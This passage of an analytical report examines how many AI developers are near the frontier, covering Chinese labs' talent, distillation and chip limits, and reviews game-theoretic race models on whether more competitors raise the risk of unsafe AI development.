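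Even with a generous allowance for error, a large part of DeepSeek's team learned their skills outside the American labs. DeepSeek also didn't need many highly cited researchers. In early 2025 its median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median contributor to OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model. The OpenAI group's average was about four times DeepSeek's because a few of its members were very widely cited. Citations are, however, a poor guide to who can train a model.

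The study also tightens the estimate of how many people a team needs. DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 authors, which gave a rough upper bound. The V3 paper of December 2024 lists 197, but only about 150 of them worked in research and engineering, while the others labelled data or handled business and compliance. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning in DeepSeek's own tests, four months after the first reasoning models appeared. If about 150 people were enough for that, the upper bound falls by half, and further if some of them were not elite.

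### Open methods, money and distillation

Chinese developers had help that a count of researchers leaves out, much of it free. DeepSeek built its smaller R1 models on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, then published its own methods and weights for others to use. The median citation count of DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because, according to Johnston and Zegart, the field took up the company's 2025 work so quickly. Open publication can explain why several Chinese developers arrived at about the same time, but not how the first of them solved a problem whose solution nobody had published.

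Money also mattered, because leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Private investors are just as patient. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026.

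The most disputed kind of help is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. The technique is common and legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

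In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounts. The White House made a broader accusation in April. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

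China's embassy had already dismissed the April accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were milder at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

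An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' case is weakest on dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs from models including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous, were out by January of that year, so GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions.

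Distilled answers can't have replaced pretraining, because there were too few of them. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude had run to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Distilled answers are more useful in the later stages of training, when a few thousand worked solutions can teach a model to reason through a problem or use a tool. A developer still needs a strong model of its own to start from, and people who can build it.

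Distillation would also leave a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting software flaws. Public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so there may be fewer good answers to copy. But by September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that the newest model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release.

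### Chips and the remaining gap

If Chinese developers have capable researchers, money and access to published methods, chips are the obvious candidate for what holds them back. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on chips that Nvidia had adapted to American export rules. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the usual estimate for the original GPT-4. The full training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour gives the much-quoted cost of under $6 million. That figure covers only one successful run, and experts whom Zegart and Johnston cite put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. A chip shortage does the most harm to the experiments before such a run and to serving customers afterwards.

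A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that limited computing power made distillation attractive, because an answer that takes a lot of computing to produce can be reused many times. Chip restrictions may therefore slow Chinese developers down while also pushing them towards a method that recovers part of the lost time, which makes the effects of the restrictions and of distillation hard to separate. Some chips are also getting past the restrictions, if the smuggling allegations in ThinkTankWeekly's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) are right.

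Two facts suggest that chips don't explain the whole gap. A developer that learns from a rival's outputs has to wait until it can use the rival's model, so the method itself causes some delay. Mistral and Amazon also trail the leaders, although neither faces export restrictions like those on China. Still, chips seem to explain the largest share of the gap, because they are the input on which Chinese developers are most clearly worse off. The evidence is circumstantial, and the further restrictions that Washington announced in November 2026 may provide a better test.

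The restrictions may still be working even though the gap in months has held steady. When the frontier rose by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month gap equalled about 8 points. At the 2026 pace of roughly 24 points a year, it equals 14, so Chinese developers have had to speed up just to stay seven months behind.

### A cap on leaders, perhaps, but not on followers

China alone added at least four teams within a year of the frontier, and many of their members came from its own universities. This is strong evidence against the idea that the world has only enough elite researchers for a few such teams. Scarce talent could still limit how many developers can lead, but a shortage of chips would explain China's record equally well.

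If only American labs agreed to halt, how quickly their Chinese rivals caught up would depend heavily on how much those rivals need new American models to learn from. Suppose the rivals were seven months behind. At their full pace, they would draw level in seven months. If half of that pace depended on fresh American outputs, they would need 14. American officials who think distillation is the main reason for China's progress should therefore expect a halt to be safer than officials who credit Chinese engineering do.

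The slowdown probably wouldn't begin at once, because Chinese developers could keep distilling models that were already public. Unreleased American models would extend the lead somewhat. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that the abilities of distilled models will last as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, better blocking would delay Chinese developers further. Without it, one of them could catch up perhaps half a year into a halt that left them out, or sooner in a field such as hacking if the four-month estimate is right.

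## Do more teams mean more corner-cutting in the original race model?

Limiting the number of contenders affects safety only if a smaller field behaves differently. The idea that fewer teams race less hard (claim 3) owes much to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), later published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, adding teams generally leads each team to cut more corners and usually makes a disaster more likely. The main exception is when teams know their own ability but not their rivals', and ability matters much more than the speed gained by skimping on safety.

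### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 that takes complete precautions scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.1.

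The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The parameter e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Most examples below use e = 0.5, so a rival's success is halfway between victory and disaster.

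The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can close any capability gap by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.9. If µ is 4, even giving up all precautions closes only a quarter of the largest possible gap.

Each team chooses its level of safety once, at the same time as the others, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on what the teams know when they choose.

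### How much safety each team chooses

**No information.** Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is d × es/µ. The cost is an extra risk of d in the races that it would have won anyway, or d/n. Gain and cost balance at

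s = µ / (en), capped at 1.

In this case, extra teams reduce the expected downside of cutting corners without increasing the reward. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. Enmity and the number of teams also affect safety only through their product, so halving either one improves safety by the same amount.

**Private information.** Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A team that lowers its safety slightly will overtake rivals that are slightly stronger. How many it overtakes depends on how steeply scores rise with capability, which is 1 − s′, where s′ is the slope of the safety rule. Gain and cost balance when

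s × e(n − 1) / (1 − s′) = x.

A straight line through zero solves this equation:

s = x / (en − e + 1), capped at 1.

Weak teams therefore take the most risk. They rarely win, so they have little to lose. With e = 0.5, a team with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4 against one rival and 0.2 against four.

**Public information.** If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, but the runner-up limits how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 0.5. If the leader chose safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.4. That would be worth nearly 0.4 to it, more than the 0.3 it would get from the leader's success. If the leader chose 0.4, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.2 to catch up, which is worth no more than letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses 0.4. In general,

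s = lead / e, capped at 1.

The number of teams matters here only because it affects how far ahead the leader is. At µ = 1, the average lead is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster. These are the results for e = 0.5 and µ = 1.

| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
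| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column. Removing one team lowers the risk more when there are fewer teams. With public information, going from three teams to two lowers it by 11 points, while going from ten to five lowers it by only 15.

### When a larger field is safer

The pattern can reverse with private information and a high µ. Let D stand for en − e + 1, the capability at which a team becomes fully safe. If µ is at least as large as D, the chance of disaster is

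(D/µ)ⁿ × 1/(n + 1).

The overall risk is the chance that the winner is weak enough to cut corners, multiplied by the average risk when it does. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, that is about 4.7 percent with two teams (14 percent × 1/3) and about 4.0 percent with five (24 percent × 1/6).

Armstrong and colleagues explain this by noting that only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. A team with capability below 1.5 wins 14 percent of two-team races but less than 1 percent of five-team races. This outweighs an opposing effect, in which D doubles from 1.5 to 3 and teams that were fully safe against one rival start to cut corners against four. On average, teams fall 19 percent short of full safety in a field of two and 38 percent short in a field of five, so corner-cutting doubles even though the chance of disaster falls slightly.

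The exception covers a limited range. At µ = 4, the risk is about 3.1 percent with three or four teams, but 6.4 percent with six and 34 percent with ten. Five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already close to 5 percent. The formula also gives an exception at very low enmity. At µ = 1 and e = 0.05, for example, the risk falls from 37 percent with two teams to 31 percent with five, despite the paper's claim that extra teams certainly make things worse when µ is low.

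### Why information usually raises the risk

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak risks little by cutting corners, and a team that knows it is about as capable as a rival can gain a lot by doing so. A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' has to choose a level of safety for the average case, in which cutting corners is less attractive.

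Whether public or private information is riskier depends on µ and on enmity. With two teams and e = 0.5, private information is riskier at µ = 1 (56 percent against 42), but public information is riskier at µ = 4 (12 percent against 4.7). With private information, a dangerous winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ rises. With public information, a dangerous winner is likely if the top two teams are close in capability. Adding teams makes that more likely, so the public-information risk at µ = 4 rises from 12 percent with two teams to 27 percent with five.

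In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now know much more about their own progress, and they can see from public rankings roughly how close their rivals are. This extra information reduces the benefit of a small field. At µ = 1, cutting the field from five teams to two lowers the risk from 60 percent to zero when teams have no information, but only from 67 to 42 percent when they have full information.

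Taken literally, the result is an argument against labs telling each other how capable their models are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing when µ and enmity are low, and more secrecy when either is high. They also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

The argument for secrecy is weaker if luck affects who wins. In the original model the highest score always wins, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the lower-scoring of two teams sometimes win. In its example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only if a lead of 0.1 in the score gives more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that threshold, public information is safer, because weak teams can see that racing is futile and strong teams can relax.

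The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented some of that race.

The model's warning also applies only to information about capability, so it gives labs no reason to hide how carefully they test their systems. Monitoring an agreement is a harder case because it often requires the same capability information that could intensify a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that when two firms can react to each other over time, hidden internal progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Labs may therefore have reason to keep their progress private when they have no agreement,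 but they need to check on each other once they have one. An outside evaluator could meet both needs by seeing each lab's progress but telling the others only whether that lab was keeping the agreement.

### One prize and one dangerous team

The model gives the whole prize to one team. Actual AI developers can come second and still earn billions, which amounts to lower enmity. Deliberate sharing also lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of an extremely large profit to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half its prize to causes that the firms value 80 percent as much as their own profits. By the paper's formula, enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.28. For five teams with no information at µ = 1, this cuts the risk from 60 to 28 percent, a larger reduction than removing two of the teams would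 achieve.

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the exception in which a larger field is safer depends on this assumption. At µ = 4 with private information, the losing teams fall short of full safety by an average of 33 percent in a field of two and 46 percent in a field of five. If the losers' safety counted for more than about 5 percent of the total and teams made the same choices as before, the larger field would be more dangerous. Teams would probably also take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that two rivals generally invest less in safety when the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Several labs now release powerful models at about the same time, so the exception probably gives little reason to expect a larger field to be safer.

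### One move

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what its rivals do. Actual labs can retaliate, follow a rival's good example or become more careful when a danger looks closer.

An experiment suggests that such responses matter. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, riskier development. People were more likely to take the risky option if their opponent had just taken it, and they also tended to take it more when they fell behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the preplanned comparison, between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, found no significant difference in behaviour. The risk in this game also fell only on the player who took it, while a disaster in the original model hurts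 everyone.

The experiment always had two players, so it can't show what adding a third would do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a version with up to five players and found no steady rise in unsafe choices as the group grew. However, how AI models play a game is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Equal enmity

The model assumes that every team dislikes losing to any other team by the same amount. In practice, an American lab might mind losing to another American lab much less than losing to a Chinese one, or much more if the two American labs compete for the same customers.

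When enmity differs between teams, a distant rival can limit the leader's safety more than a close one. Suppose capabilities are public and the runner-up is 0.2 behind the leader with enmity of 0.25. The leader can choose safety of up to 0.8 without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. But a third team, 0.4 behind with enmity of 1, would try to overtake if the leader's safety were above 0.4, so the leader has to stay at that level. Removing the runner-up would leave two teams and make the race no safer, while reconciling the leader with the third team would help much more.

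Enmity is also lower when a disaster would be worse. The original model can therefore use low enmity to represent a disaster whose cost exceeds the value of winning, although Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give disaster a separate cost and present this as a departure from that model. Suppose victory is worth 1 to a team, a rival's victory 0 and a disaster −4. On the original scale, where disaster is 0 and victory is 1, the rival's victory is worth 0.8, so enmity is 0.2. With five teams at µ = 1, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the risk of disaster from 60 percent to zero if there is no information, and from 67 to 39 percent if information is public.

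The most important disagreement the model brings out is probably about how much enmity there is between teams. People who think a disaster could kill everyone, and that lab leaders act on that belief, should set enmity close to zero and worry less about the number of teams. The number of teams should worry people much more if they think lab leaders see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, or don't take the risk of disaster seriously.

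### A fixed number of equally promising teams

The model takes the number of teams as given, so no team can choose to stay out of the race. It also assumes that each added team is as likely as the existing ones to be the strongest. This doesn't hold for the wider counts of contenders in December 2026, because most of the developers added by allowing a longer lag are followers. When information is public and enmity is equal, a team that is certain to be weaker than the runner-up has no effect on the leader's safety. Going from three real contenders to ten should therefore increase the risk by less than in the table, unless the followers are unusually hostile or can cause a disaster themselves.

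A shortage of researchers, by contrast, would make each additional team more dangerous, because teams would differ less in capability and have more to gain from cutting corners. The model doesn't include a limited supply of talent that teams must share, so five teams can be as capable as two. With two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and no information, the risk is zero. If three more teams join and µ stays at 2, the risk is 20 percent. If the five teams have to divide the same researchers and µ falls in proportion, to 0.8, the risk is 68 percent.

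### Safety that always costs speed

Full safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only a fifth of a unit, the race would work as if µ were five times as large. For five teams at µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk would fall from 67 to 22 percent with public information and from 72 to about 1 percent with private information.

Some safety work may not slow developers down. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and a company with a record of accidents can lose customers. The race model applies best to precautions that mainly cause delay, such as holding back a finished system for months of testing.

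Nobody has measured µ or enmity for the actual labs, so the percentages are useful for comparing changes but not as forecasts. With public information, the risk for five teams would fall by 45 percentage points if safety slowed them down only one-fifth as much, while removing three of the five teams would lower it by 25.

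## What do newer models say about adding competitors?

In the 2013 race model, an extra team brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others. Newer models make different assumptions about where a newcomer's resources come from and how much danger it adds, and these assumptions largely determine whether another competitor makes the race worse.

### Splitting a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous.

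An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose N firms split a fixed pool of resources equally, and each divides its share between speed and safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed. The chance that AGI is safe is 0.8 times the share of the whole pool spent on safety. If AGI is safe, the firm that builds it gains 100 points and the others gain nothing. If it is unsafe, every firm loses 100 points.

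A firm that moves money from safety to speed raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, but it also makes AGI less safe. As the field grows, the loss of safety matters less to each firm because it is less likely to win the prize, and each firm has more rivals to take chances from. In the Nash equilibrium with N firms, the share of the pool spent on speed is (N − 1) / 2N.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of doom | Value to a firm if it builds AGI | Value to a firm if a rival does |
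|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 40% | +20 | −40 |
| 4 | 38% | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| 6 | 42% | 53% | −7 | −53 |
| 10 | 45% | 56% | −12 | −56 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the turning point the critical market size. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, even the winner expects a loss, but the firms still race. In the example, the critical size is four. With ten firms, the winner expects to lose 12 points, but it would lose 56 if a rival succeeded, so winning is still better by 44. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from doom. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

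In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anybody, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. This result depends on players treating the catastrophe as something their own choices can't change. In the example above, a firm's safety spending does lower the risk, and if the loss from doom were 200 points instead of 100, four firms would cut the share spent on speed from 38 to 25 percent. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a lab more if the lab thinks its own caution makes a difference.

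In the fixed-pool model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed can sometimes improve the outcome, partly because private firms respond by becoming more careful.

### When the scarce resource is researchers

The assumption of a fixed pool fits researchers better than money. New companies can attract new investors, but if the number of elite researchers is fixed, new companies must hire them from existing labs. Suppose 1,000 elite researchers work in four equal labs and divide their time as in the example. About 375 work on speed and 625 on safety. If the same people spread out over ten labs, 450 work on speed and 550 on safety, so 75 researchers have moved from safety to speed.

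The split does more damage if labs keep their safety work to themselves. Each of the ten labs would then have only 55 safety researchers to rely on, compared with about 156 for each of the four. The example leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that all safety work protects everybody.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when the number is below a critical size, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but make it more dangerous when the number is above that size. A shortage of researchers could therefore keep the number of labs down while leaving each lab with too few people to work on safety. Training more researchers, or using AI to do their work, would reduce the risk only if the field is below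 its critical size, which is unknown for the actual industry.

Researchers are also harder to reassign than units of a budget. A specialist in testing models for dangerous behaviour may be much less useful for making them more capable, and may resign if told to switch. This would weaken the shift towards speed, at least in the short run.

### What a month's delay costs a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own chips, so newcomers take no resources from existing labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs,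 every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize.

Going more slowly can lower the danger because safety research has longer to progress before models become very capable. The model adds up danger over time as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every lab took one more month. A single lab that considers a month's delay compares three things:

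- **Less danger.** The lab causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes V/N.
- **Later profits.** Waiting a month costs r, the monthly discount rate.
- **Worse odds.** A month's delay cuts the lab's chance of winning by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N, where κ (kappa) measures how much a head start counts. The prize makes up a share π of what the lab expects to earn, so the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.

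The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. A month's delay is then worthwhile if V ≥ r, because no lab falls behind and the labs collectively take into account the whole reduction in danger.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at about 7.5 percent, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three labs, π is one half, and a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The threshold is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four. It rises as labs join because each lab has more rivals to lose ground to, even though the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value.

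| Scenario | Compute spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

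These percentages come from illustrative inputs and are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show how the outcome changes relative to it. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

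In the main scenario, removing one of three labs lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. An unlimited common rule lowers it by 69 points but stretches the race to almost six years. If the labs agree to a delay of at most one year, the risk is 47 percent, only a little lower than with two labs and no agreement. Making every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk to 54 percent, about the same as removing a lab, even though the labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability. By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

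### Does a new lab add danger of its own?

Gan's main scenario divides the same total hazard among the labs, however many there are, as long as they go at the same pace. This isolates the effect of competition on each lab's choices, but it also means that closing a lab reduces the danger only if the others slow down.

Gan therefore also tries holding each lab's own hazard fixed, so that a lab counts the same danger from its own work however many rivals it has. The threshold for accepting a month's delay is then 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Adding labs beyond the third can make every lab slow down slightly, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab expects to earn.

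In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk still rises with every added lab. If all labs kept the pace of the three-lab race, the chance of catastrophe would be 60 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 90 percent with five, because more labs could cause one. The changes in pace alter these figures but not their order. A smaller field is therefore safer in this version mainly because fewer labs could cause a catastrophe, and hardly at all because each lab races less.

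An earlier model by Polborn (2025), a co-author of the fixed-pool paper, gives the opposite result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that two is the worst possible number of competitors and that adding more makes everybody more careful. Players choose how few restrictions to put on a technology, and the risk depends only on the most reckless player. They all end up equally reckless, because a player that is more careful than the rest becomes weaker without making anyone safer.

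In this model, a catastrophe is equally bad for a player no matter how many others it hits, so the deterrent to recklessness hardly weakens as more players join. The temptation to be reckless does weaken, because a little more recklessness is less likely to secure victory over nine rivals than over one. The result holds if no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

Suppose the risk rises in proportion to recklessness, winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, and being twice as strong as a rival gives a player eight times its chance of winning. In the safest equilibrium, the risk is about 6.7 percent with two players, 4.7 with five and 3.4 with ten. (Polborn's own formula gives lower figures for five and ten, because it checks only whether a player would gain from being slightly more reckless, and a large jump can pay when a small one doesn't.)

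Polborn's opening example is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Either bombs above a certain strength do this or they don't, so a second bomb of the same strength adds no risk. AI accidents seem less likely to work that way, because labs train different systems and make different mistakes. If each lab were a separate source of risk and made the same choices as before, the total risk would be 13 percent with two labs and 29 percent with ten. The argument that larger fields are safer therefore fits a single shared danger, such as a flaw in a method that every lab uses, much better than it fits separate accidents.

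### If labs published everything

In Gan's model, competition has no effect on speed if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so moving faster doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry, bringing everyone's profits closer and raising everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore makes the same trade-off as a common rule would, V ≥ r. This condition doesn't depend on the number of labs, so ten labs would go no faster than two.

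In practice, publication would fall well short of this. If labs published after three months, a lab with a new finding would still have a three-month lead, which multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.25. A lab could also hold back its best results while using everybody else's, and the model includes no way to prevent this. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could read the findings too. Partial openness might even have the disadvantages of both systems, since published methods help new contenders enter while the remaining secrets give them something to race for.

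### When one firm holds back

The two 2026 models differ on how much one firm can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. The Harris School of Public Policy's account does not give the size of the rivals' slowdown.

In Gan's model, if one of three racing labs cuts its capability research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction the same rule achieves when it binds all three labs. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though catastrophe is less likely.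 A lab in that position would want its rivals bound too before it slowed down that much.

Smaller steps may not lead rivals to slow down. When one lab eases off slightly, the others' chances of winning improve. A rival that already had a good chance gains less from extra speed and eases off too, but a rival with a poor chance may speed up because winning now seems more achievable. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value that each lab keeps anyway. With two labs, they always do. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the basic value, and with four, more than eight times. This is a separate reason to expect restraint to spread more easily in a very small field, even without an agreement.

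### Races in which teams copy success

In evolutionary models, teams imitate successful behaviour instead of calculating their best move. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), skipping safety makes a team s times as fast, but a setback wipes out its gains with probability p. The team that finishes first takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it.

In a short race, where the final prize far outweighs any profits along the way, the teams do better on average if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe whenever

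p > 1 − 1/s.

The number of teams makes no difference here. But safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is now 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if every team in its race is safe. An unsafe team can win against any mixture of rivals, and larger groups are more likely to contain at least one.

If skipping safety makes teams 1.5 times as fast, they are all better off developing safely once the chance of a setback passes 33 percent. But safe development spreads only when that chance passes 78 percent with two teams, 94 percent with five and 98 percent with ten. Between 33 and 78 percent, even two teams drift into unsafe development, so reducing the number of teams helps only when the chance of a setback is above 78 percent.

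In a long race, teams gain mainly from the profits they make along the way. Adding teams then makes safety less worthwhile for them as a group, because they share one market while each pays the full cost of its own safety work. Suppose the market is worth six times that cost in each round and nobody detects unsafe teams. With two teams, they are better off if all of them work safely when the chance of a setback is above 33 percent. With five teams, the chance has to be above 83 percent. This calculation counts only the developers' payoffs, so it doesn't show that the public would be better off with less safety.

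Who competes with whom may matter as much as how many teams there are. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that each raced only against their neighbours in a network. When every firm had four or eight neighbours, the results were almost the same as when every firm competed with all the others. Unsafe development became much rarer when a few firms had far more rivals than the rest, because those firms could influence many others. These simulations used populations of 100 or more, in which behaviour spreads gradually, so half a dozen frontier labs may behave quite differently.

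### Which assumption fits AI

The best assumption depends on where a new contender comes from. When researchers leave one lab to start another, as Anthropic's founders did, the fixed-pool model describes the staffing well, although the new company usually raises new money for chips. DeepSeek fits that model poorly because many of its researchers trained and worked only in China. It added people to the field and another lab where something could go wrong, so Gan's version, with a fixed hazard for each lab, fits it better.

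For AI, the case that having fewer contenders reduces total danger looks stronger than the case that it makes each contender race less hard. The table shows how much the second claim depends on what stays fixed as firms join.

| Model | Held fixed as firms are added | Effect on each firm | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Spends a larger share on speed | Rises |
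| Gan, main scenario | Each lab's compute, and the industry's hazard at a given pace | Races harder, up to a limit | Rises |
| Gan, alternative | Each lab's compute and its own hazard | May slow slightly beyond three labs | Rises in the cases calculated |
| Polborn | The value of winning and each player's loss in a catastrophe | Becomes more careful beyond two players | Falls |
| Han and colleagues, short race | The speed gained by skipping safety and the chance of a setback | More likely to copy unsafe rivals | Rises if setbacks are very likely, otherwise little change |

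## Is a close race between a few labs worse than a race among many?

A close race between a few labs can be worse than a race among many. In the original race model with public information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and two teams are 0.1 apart, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If ten teams compete at the same enmity and the leader is 0.4 ahead, it chooses safety of 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent.

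### How more teams narrow the lead

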